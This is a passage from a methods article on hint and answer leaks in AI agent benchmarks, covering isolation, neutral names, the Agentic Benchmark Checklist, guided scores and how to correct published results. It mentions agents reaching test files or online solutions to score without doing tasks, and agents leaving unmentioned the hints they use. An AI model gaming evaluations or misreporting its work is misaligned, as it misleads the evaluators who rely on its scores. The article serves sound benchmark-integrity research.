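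New layouts also don't stop a developer from building a strategy for the game into the scaffold. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's report on its interactive puzzle games, describes scaffolds that researchers built around three public games. With one of these scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. ARC Prize concludes that such scaffolds don't carry over to unseen games. But neither game is among the three that the report lists as targets, so the figures suggest that the scaffold carries over to some unseen games and not others. To counter such scaffolds, ARC Prize keeps most of its games private and gives them different mechanics from the public ones.

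Demonstrations can come from a different kind of task than the one being tested. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used this design in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* for planning problems, where a model reads a formal description of a world and writes a full sequence of actions. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, and showed each model two solved examples from other domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best of three conventional planning programs solved 234.

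Mismatched examples drastically lowered scores in ALFWorld, perhaps because its prompts, unlike the planning prompts, did not define every available action. The models tested on planning were also much newer, and Corrêa and colleagues did not run a version with matching examples, so their results don't show how much the mismatch lowered scores. Unrelated examples can still convey a general method, so they are unsuitable for supporting a claim that the model devises its own.

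### Neutral names

The names of places and actions can give information away too. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (2025) reports a test of PlanGPT, a model trained for planning, on a grid where each location's name contained its coordinates, as in "loc-x1-y2". When the researchers replaced the names with random ones, the model failed completely, although the description still contained everything needed to solve the problem. ARC Prize identifies each of its games by a four-character code and keeps the descriptive names private, because they could hint at the goal or the mechanics.

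Corrêa and colleagues reran their 360 problems with random strings in place of all names. The conventional planners were unaffected.

| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

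Neutral names don't hide a puzzle that the model can recognise from its structure alone. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified four of the eight domains this way. This recognition probably explains little of its score, since it lost a net seven problems in those four domains and the same number in the other four.

The choice of replacement words also affects performance. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), the accuracy of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on a block-stacking puzzle ranged from 5% to 47% across several substitute vocabularies. The model did worst when the new words suggested a coherent story, such as a gardening cycle. Random strings led it to recognise the original puzzle. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), hiding the names lowered performance only mildly across 35 games, and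 performance was better with random strings than with placeholders such as "term1".

A drop in performance after renaming can mean that the model had relied on the original names or that the new ones confused it. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) recommends using renamed tasks alongside the ordinary version, which seems right because words have their usual meanings in most real tasks.

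### Isolation, clean starts and fixed prompts

Telling an agent not to open the answer file is a weak safeguard. According to *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), isolation must be "structural rather than instructional", because nothing compels the agent to obey. The benchmark's task packages omit the answer key and the grader's internals, and the agent runs in a sandbox with no path back to the benchmark's code.

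Designers can test such a barrier by planting a marked file, called a canary, and checking that the agent can't read it. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) did this and confirmed that its agent could see neither the canary nor the reference solutions. It also states that the network was not isolated, so an agent could in principle have found material online. Some tasks need a network connection. Dong and colleagues suggest a list of allowed sites for closed tasks and, for tasks on the live web, a time stamp and a log of every source the agent retrieves.

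Even perfect isolation of the agent does not prevent a leak if the scaffold can read the hidden state and prints it in the prompt. Isolation that once worked may also stop working later. After their AutoLab audit, Shao and colleagues call for a new check whenever the task files, grader, scaffold or scoring rule changes.

Clearing the agent's memory and resetting the environment between attempts prevents leaks from earlier runs. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a checking program builds each environment twice from a clean state and compares the files, calendars, notes and email. This shows that the starting state is reproducible, but it could miss something an agent leaves behind, so a designer should also compare the environment before the first run with the one the next run receives.

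A benchmark also needs a rule for when to repeat a run. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* allows a repeat only when the infrastructure failed, because repeating runs in which the agent did badly would give it extra chances to pass.

Developers can leak test information into the prompt by watching an agent fail on test episodes and adding advice that would have helped. They can avoid this by developing the prompt on separate practice layouts and freezing it before anyone sees the test set. ARC Prize gives every model the same short prompt, telling it little more than that it is playing a game and should win. ARC Prize also released a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions, to show that scores on those games are not evidence of ability.

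A prompt finalized too early can put some models at a disadvantage, as the reply format did to the Claude models in ALFWorld. Developers should find and fix such format problems for every model while still using the practice layouts.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues released the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, the best-known attempt to turn such lessons into rules. They collected 17 agent benchmarks that major AI companies had used since January 2024 or that had won conference awards. They combined the good practices and known faults of these benchmarks with software testing methods and their own experience as developers. According to the team's post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, the checklist has 43 items, of which 10 concern the task, 20 the grading and 13 the reporting of results.

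One item requires that the agent have no access to the correct answers. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, failed it because agents could reach the test files and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Another item requires developers to clear all data from previous runs. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, left correct results in memory that the agent's program could read.

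The checklist also calls for an oracle solver, a program that solves every task automatically, to guard against the opposite error of setting a task that nobody can solve. But a solver with access to the pit locations will always reach the exit in World B, even if the designer forgets the "inspect" command. A second solver that receives only the agent's context would reveal the omission, because it would succeed only 12.5% of the time.

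Some graders replay a reference solution to work out the correct final state, and this code can have bugs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) calls this code the one part a benchmark doesn't test and proposes simple checks, such as confirming that grading the same result twice gives the same verdict and that the order in which the grader scores episodes doesn't affect the scores.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with tasks in seven, faulty grading in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten. KernelBench overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points, while OSWorld understated one agent's success on browser tasks by 28 points because websites had changed since its release. During the development of CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, the checklist helped remove an overestimate of 33 points.

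The checklist's scores are a poor guide to how serious a fault is, because every item counts equally. The project's page, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives SWE-Lancer 80 out of 100 for its tasks, even though an agent can get a perfect score on it without doing any work. GAIA, a test of general assistants, gets only 60 because it does not specify tool versions or state rate limits, and lacks error handling and an oracle solver.

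The isolation item can also miss leaks in the prompt. TAU-bench passed it because its agents cannot access the file system, yet its official code included a ready-made agent whose prompt examples contained test tasks. Designers should therefore apply this item to everything the model reads.

The checklist appeared in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings as *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew on it for a 30-question checklist and an automated auditor. The auditor achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving a single task. The flaws it found included leaked answers in WebArena, which had passed the original checklist's isolation item a year earlier.

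*TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test on scanned financial records, includes a self-assessment against the original checklist. It rates isolation only "Partly", although the answer key was never in the agent's container, and a frozen setup "No", because an outside service changed its tools during the run. Such candid self-assessment may be rare. The project's page invites outside assessments, but the checklist's team wrote all ten listed there.

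### When a prompt contains too little

Removing everything from a prompt that might help can make a capable model fail, because the model may not know what the tester wants. In Boat Race, for example, stating the goal raised one model's score. Bare prompts also differ from ordinary use, in which people usually explain the job and often add an example, so a score obtained without either may poorly predict how the agent would perform in practice.

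The objection matters most in tests for dangerous abilities. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know the most a determined user could get it to do, and that user will try examples, tools and long instructions. A low score from a bare prompt could lead the company to release a model that is more dangerous than it appears.

ARC-AGI-3 provides strong evidence that a sparse context can hide a model's ability. When the benchmark was released, the best model scored 0.5%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when the scaffold kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. On one game, no leading model had passed the first level under the official scaffold, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these changes.

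In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared two scaffolds with the same model. The first carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and the second also preserved the model's reasoning between moves. With the second scaffold, the score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% at the highest reasoning effort and from 38.6% to 98.4% at medium effort.

The agent produced the preserved reasoning itself during the current game, so using it doesn't undermine a claim about exploration, and the lower scores understated what the model could do. But ARC Prize describes the preserved state as opaque, so outside auditors can't search it for leaks as they can a prompt.

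### Keeping the task and removing the answer

These objections show that a list of permitted information can be too short, but they don't justify giving the agent the solution to the test episode, which neither an ordinary user nor an attacker would have for a new problem. A test for dangerous abilities can permit tools, advice on method, working memory and many demonstrations, as long as the demonstrations come from other layouts. Failure with all this help is much better evidence that a model lacks the ability than failure with a bare prompt.

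The help has to be narrower if the results are to support a claim about unprompted caution. In World B, the designer could add a short demonstration from an empty room that shows every command once, including "inspect". The agent would learn how to reply and what each command does, but nothing about the pits. The demonstration should not show an expert inspecting gaps before entering them, since that would give away the behaviour under test.

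Practice can replace some of the explanation. Each ARC-AGI-3 game opens with an easy level that teaches the basic interaction without instructions. Players can sometimes pass it by luck, so it counts for only one fifteenth of the score in a five-level game. In World B, an agent could practise on a separate map and keep what it learned about the commands, as long as the test map is new.

Designers can also have people try a task to check that it is clear with few instructions. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and accepted only games that at least two of them completed on their first encounter. This shows that the game is solvable without instructions, but it is a weak test of clarity, since up to eight of the ten may have failed. People may also share assumptions about games with the designers that a model lacks. If the benchmark's claim doesn't require the agent to discover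 the goal, stating the goal in the prompt is safer than relying on this test.

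## Reporting results that hold without the leak

How much help an agent should get depends on the claim being tested, so a single score is rarely enough for every question. Researchers can run the same agent with different amounts of information and report all the results. Readers can then use the score that fits their question and see how much each piece of information changed the score.

### One agent under several conditions

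The table gives an example of such a report for World A. The agent and its results are made up, but the last two rows and the best possible rates follow from the rules of the grid. The agent plays 240 episodes in each condition, ten for each of the 24 possible goals. The format examples are two sample replies, "up" and "down".

| Condition | Successes in 240 episodes | Best possible rate | Sentence the result would justify |
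|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 48 (20%) | 33% | "With only the rules, the agent finds a hidden goal 60% as often as a perfect searcher." |
| Format examples only | 72 (30%) | 33% | "With two sample replies, it finds a hidden goal 90% as often as a perfect searcher." |
| Partial hint: the goal's row | 192 (80%) | 100% | "If it knows the row, it usually finds the goal in time." |
| Full hint: the goal's exact square | 235 (98%) | 100% | "It can walk to a known square." |
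| Blind baseline: a program that repeats the two sample replies in turn | 10 (4%) | Not applicable | "Copying the sample replies does not explain the agent's 30%." |
| Uninformed ceiling | 80 (33%) | 33% | "Without extra information, no agent can average more than one third." |

A claim about exploration should be based on the 30%, reported next to the ceiling. The 30% is close to the best any agent could achieve, but it looks poor without the ceiling for comparison. The 98% is more impressive but supports only a claim about walking to a known square. The gap between the first two rows suggests that the agent had trouble with the reply format, so the 20% probably understates how well it searches.

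The blind baseline can reveal a problem with examples that look harmless. If the sample replies had been "up" and "right", the program would have moved diagonally across the board, visited eight different squares and reached the ceiling. The agent's 30% would then not have been evidence that it can search, because it could have achieved that score by copying the examples.

Using the same goals in every condition allows a paired comparison, which measures the effect of each hint more precisely. The baseline and the ceiling need no calls to a model, so researchers can report them even when they can't afford many runs.

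Hints can also change a safety score. Phan and colleagues tested agents on text adventures, using a harm score that adds up each agent's harmful actions. For 9 of the 12 models in their main results, the score was higher with the hint booklets, perhaps because agents that got further had more opportunities to do harm. A safety score measured with hints therefore may not apply to play without them.

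### Guided and unguided scores

Some security benchmarks already measure the help given to agents. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) divides hacking puzzles into series of questions that lead to the solution. In one puzzle, the agent has to get past a login page and find a secret string, the flag. To answer the questions, it must identify the file with the login details, the file with the flaw, the vulnerable operator in that file, the kind of value that gets past the check, and finally the flag.

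They report three scores:

- **Unguided:** the share of puzzles the agent solves without the questions.
- **Subtask-guided:** the share in which it answers the final question correctly after working through the others.
- **Subtask:** the average share of questions it answers correctly.

The table shows their results for one attempt at each of the 40 puzzles.

| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtask |
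|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

A different model leads in each column. With guidance, Llama 3.1 405B solved six puzzles instead of three, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one fewer than it did without guidance. With a single attempt per puzzle, a difference of one puzzle means little.

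The gap between guided and unguided scores doesn't measure the effect of the questions alone. An agent had 15 steps for a whole puzzle without guidance but 5 steps per question with it, so it had 25 steps for the five questions of the login puzzle. The questions also reveal answers. The third names the file that the second asks for, and in the published example GPT-4o got the second question wrong and the third right.

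Guided scores can still indicate what a model might do with some help. In a later experiment with three attempts and a different scaffold, the hardest puzzle that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved without guidance had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes. With guidance, it solved one that had taken over two hours.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests agents with four levels of information about flaws in real software: none, the general category of the flaw, the category plus the title of a report about it, and the full report. OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model did best without information, finding a flaw in 12.5% of cases, and reached 47.5% with the full report. A simpler agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 5% without information to 67.5% with the full report. The full report also changes the task, because the agent then has to exploit one particular flaw instead of finding any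 flaw.

Even the category alone helped the agents. The flaws that all eight found were worth $9,700 in rewards without it and $18,705 with it. There are fewer than 1,000 categories, so this hint carries less than 10 bits of information. An attacker without it could try every category, which would take at most 1,000 times as many runs.

Other benchmarks also vary how much help the agent gets. *ExploitGym* (2026) lets testers separately include or withhold each of three pieces of information about a software flaw. In one game in *FlashAdventure* (2025), the agent receives a hint only after 100 steps without progress. Weak agents then get more help than strong ones, so reports should give the number of hints alongside the score.

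*EA-Bench* (2026) counts the facts an agent asks for and subtracts the smallest number that would determine the correct output. A negative result may mean that the agent stopped before it knew enough, not that it was efficient.

### Measuring help in bits

A success rate of zero doesn't show how close an agent came. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this problem in 2024, in a study of dangerous capabilities, by estimating how many bits of human help an agent needed to finish a task. They used the following procedure for parts of a task that the agent never completed alone:

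1. The model proposes several possible next actions.
2. A program removes duplicates and sorts the rest, starting with the one the model considers most probable.
3. A human expert picks the first action that seems likely to make progress.
4. If this action is number *i* on the list, the help costs log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits.

Choosing the first action on the list counts as 1 bit of help, the second as 2.58 bits and the third as 3.58 bits. These values are based on the assumption that the model would have chosen action *i* without help with probability 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which adds up to 1 over an unlimited list. If the whole task takes *B* bits of help, the estimated chance of success without help is 2^(−*B*).

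In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong hoped that such a measure would change gradually as models improve, unlike a pass or fail. But the success rate estimated from it can be far too low. Suppose an agent in World B guesses at every wall, and the expert has to overrule its first suggestion at two of the three. The help amounts to 1 + 2.58 + 2.58, or about 6.17 bits, which implies a success rate of 1 in 72, whereas an agent that guesses actually succeeds 1 time in 8.

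Easy steps make the estimate worse. If the route includes nine other moves and the agent's first suggestion is right each time, those moves still add nine bits and lower the estimate to 1 in 36,864. The bit count is therefore useful mainly for comparing agents on the same task with the same expert.

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) avoids this problem by using the model's own probabilities to measure how much guidance it receives. The model writes multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to every answer. A second model, which has access to the solution, picks an answer, and an answer with probability *p* counts as −log₂ *p* bits of guidance. An agent in World B that assigns equal probability to both gaps receives 1 bit at each wall and 0 bits for moves to which it assigns probability 1. The total is 3 bits, which corresponds exactly to its real success rate of 1/8.

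Wen and colleagues prove that if a guided run uses *K* bits of guidance, the model's chance of success without guidance is at least the average of 2^(−*K*) over guided runs. Without a guide, the model samples each answer from the probabilities it stated. It therefore gives all the guide's answers from a run with probability 2^(−*K*), and it may also succeed with other answers.

They used the method to test whether models could come up with the main ideas of 87 research papers from May to September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 needed a median of 69.9 bits, and the open model GLM 5.3 needed 102.4. Even the lower figure guarantees only that the success rate is at least about 1 in 10²¹. The real rate could be much higher, so a large bit count is not evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

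*The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) measures the value of a hint to a particular model. In the simplest version, this is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the model's success probability with the hint to its success probability without it. For the made-up agent in World A, the exact square is worth log₂(0.98/0.30), or about 1.7 bits, although it contains 4.58 bits of information about the goal.

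This value is zero for an agent that always succeeds without the hint, even if the hint saves it a long search. Pass's full measure also includes the amount of thinking. A hint worth *b* bits reduces the computation needed to produce the result by a factor of 2^*b*, through a higher success rate, less thinking or both.

Reports of failures should also describe the test conditions. In the milestone method, also from Phuong and colleagues, testers start the agent from prepared points within a task, with the earlier steps already done. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what testers can conclude if an agent fails ten times at each of four milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, testers can be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing within 169 attempts at individual steps is at most 1%. If the agent keeps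 its progress after a failure, that limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the prepared starting points, an assumption the test doesn't check.

### What others need to check a result

Outsiders can check a score for leaks only if they can see the agent's inputs. Each item below allows a different check.

| What to publish | What others can then check |
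|---|---|
| The full prompt at every step | Whether it contains hints, answers or advice |
| The source of each demonstration | Whether it overlaps with the test tasks |
| The random seeds | Whether the layouts vary, and how another agent does on the same ones |
| The scaffold's version and settings | Whether a rerun uses the same program, tools and internet access |
| The contents of memory before each run | Whether notes from earlier attempts remain |
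| Complete trajectories, including failures | What the agent read and did, and whether it had the leak when it failed |

A short prompt is easy to publish. *TALES* (2025), a collection of text games, prints its three-sentence prompt in full, so readers can see that it states the goal, gives one sample command and advises the agent to try "help" when stuck.

Such openness isn't standard yet. *EvalCards* (2025) describes how difficult it was to gather consistent evaluation details for three popular models. The documentation for one programming benchmark didn't specify whether to allow internet access. CAISI allowed it, then learned from other testers' published transcripts that they had not. Public logs for the same benchmark also let people measure the effect of a loophole after someone found it.

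The main argument against publishing everything is that the tasks and their solutions may end up in later models' training data, which would replace a prompt leak with training contamination. The risk depends on the task. A published trajectory from World A reveals little about the next episode because the goal moves, but one from a hacking puzzle may contain the flag.

CAISI suggests publishing a representative subset of tasks and sharing solutions only on request. The subset should be chosen at random, because a developer who chooses which transcripts to release can leave out the suspicious ones. The leaderboard run by Kapoor and colleagues offers all its transcripts for download in encrypted form, with decryption instructions, according to its *TAU-bench Airline* page. Encryption probably keeps the transcripts out of data that companies collect automatically, but it doesn't stop anyone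 who wants to train on them.

Another option is to keep the tasks secret and have an independent organisation run the tests. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen. Secrecy protects the tasks, but outsiders must trust the organisation to find any leaks in its own prompts. For tasks with fixed answers, a reasonable compromise is to let a few independent auditors see everything immediately and to publish the withheld material when the tasks are retired.

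After the cases involving ForgeCode and other agents, Terminal-Bench announced that developers must submit trajectories for all passing runs. A language-model judge reviews them, and developers can challenge its decisions. Terminal-Bench also plans to release the judge so that developers can check their runs before submitting them. The release would help honest developers find mistakes, but it would also let a dishonest developer revise a submission until the judge no longer flags it.

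Estimating how much a leak raised the score requires examining failed runs as well as passing ones. Passing runs are where to look for leaked answers that an agent used, but the estimate also depends on how often an agent had a leaked answer and still failed.

### Correcting a published score

Suppose an agent passes 68 of 100 tasks, and an auditor then finds that the prompt contained the answers to 20 of the 100. The agent passed all 20 of these and 48 of the other 80. Suppose also that the 20 tasks are unusually hard, and that the agent would have passed only 6 of them without the answers. Its true score is then 54%, but the usual corrections give different results.

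| Correction | New score | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the affected tasks | 60% | Too high if they were harder than the rest, too low if they were easier |
| Count the affected runs as failures | 48% | Too low if the agent could have solved any of them |
| Rerun the affected tasks with a clean prompt | 54% on average | Depends on whether anything else changed |
| Withdraw the result | None | Can distort comparisons with results that nobody has checked |

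Dropping tasks requires little effort and no access to the model. To keep a comparison fair, researchers must drop the same tasks for every agent. They should choose those tasks by whether the answer was in the context. If they drop only the runs where an agent cheated, an agent that looks for answers mainly when it is stuck will lose its hardest tasks. CAISI suggests discarding runs with cheating when they are rare and automatically counting them as failures when they are common.

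A rerun is usually best because it directly measures how well the agent does without the leak. It should include every run that contained the leak, whether or not the agent passed. If researchers repeat only the passing runs, chance can only lower the score. The rerun should also use the original model and scaffold, since a newer version might do better for unrelated reasons. The clean prompt must keep any necessary instructions that appeared alongside the answer, or the new score will be too low.

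If a rerun is impossible, researchers can report a range. Without the answers, the agent in the example would have passed between none and all of the 20 affected tasks, so its score would be between 48% and 68%, regardless of how difficult those tasks were.

Withdrawal is appropriate when a leak may have affected every run or when nobody can determine which runs it affected. Kapoor and colleagues withdrew only the results of the TAU-bench agent with the leaked examples and left a dated explanation on the leaderboard, so anyone who had cited those scores could learn why they were removed. But withdrawal can put developers who publish transcripts at a disadvantage, since they may lose a result because of a leak while a developer who publishes nothing keeps a score that could have the same problem.

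Terminal-Bench chooses a penalty based partly on who caused the leak. If a model exploits a loophole, for example by finding a solution online, the run scores zero. If the developer changes the benchmark or gives the agent information about specific tasks, Terminal-Bench removes the whole submission and decides case by case whether the developer may resubmit. It applied the first rule to ForgeCode and removed the agents OB-1 and Pilot. A rerun without the leak, published separately from the penalty, would also show what the agent can do.

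### Claims that match the evidence

Many overstated claims can be supported if they include what information the agent had and how well it performed without that information. The first pair and the last two pairs below use made-up results, and the others use results from published experiments.

| Overstated claim | Supportable claim |
|---|---|
| The agent explores World A almost perfectly. | The agent reached a known square in 98% of episodes and found a hidden goal in 30%, where 33% is the best possible rate. |
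| GPT-4 is nearly perfect at finding rewards on a grid. | GPT-4 reached a reward in a known corner in 99–100% of episodes and a randomly placed hidden reward in 70–84%. |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct can plan household tasks. | GPT-3.5-Instruct solved 51% of household tasks with two solved examples of the same kind in its prompt, and 5% with examples of another kind. |
| GPT-5 can get 70% of the way through classic text adventures by itself. | GPT-5 reached 70% of checkpoints with hint booklets and 38% without them, and could return to earlier points in both cases. |
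| Qwen3-235B-Thinking accepts being shut down. | Qwen3-235B-Thinking walked onto a shutdown square that it had mistaken for an item to collect. |
| The agent did not use the leaked answer. | None of 30 transcripts mentions the answer, but this model mentions only about 70% of the hints it uses. |
| The agent cannot do the task. | The agent failed ten times from each of four prepared starting points, with the tools and time limit described. |
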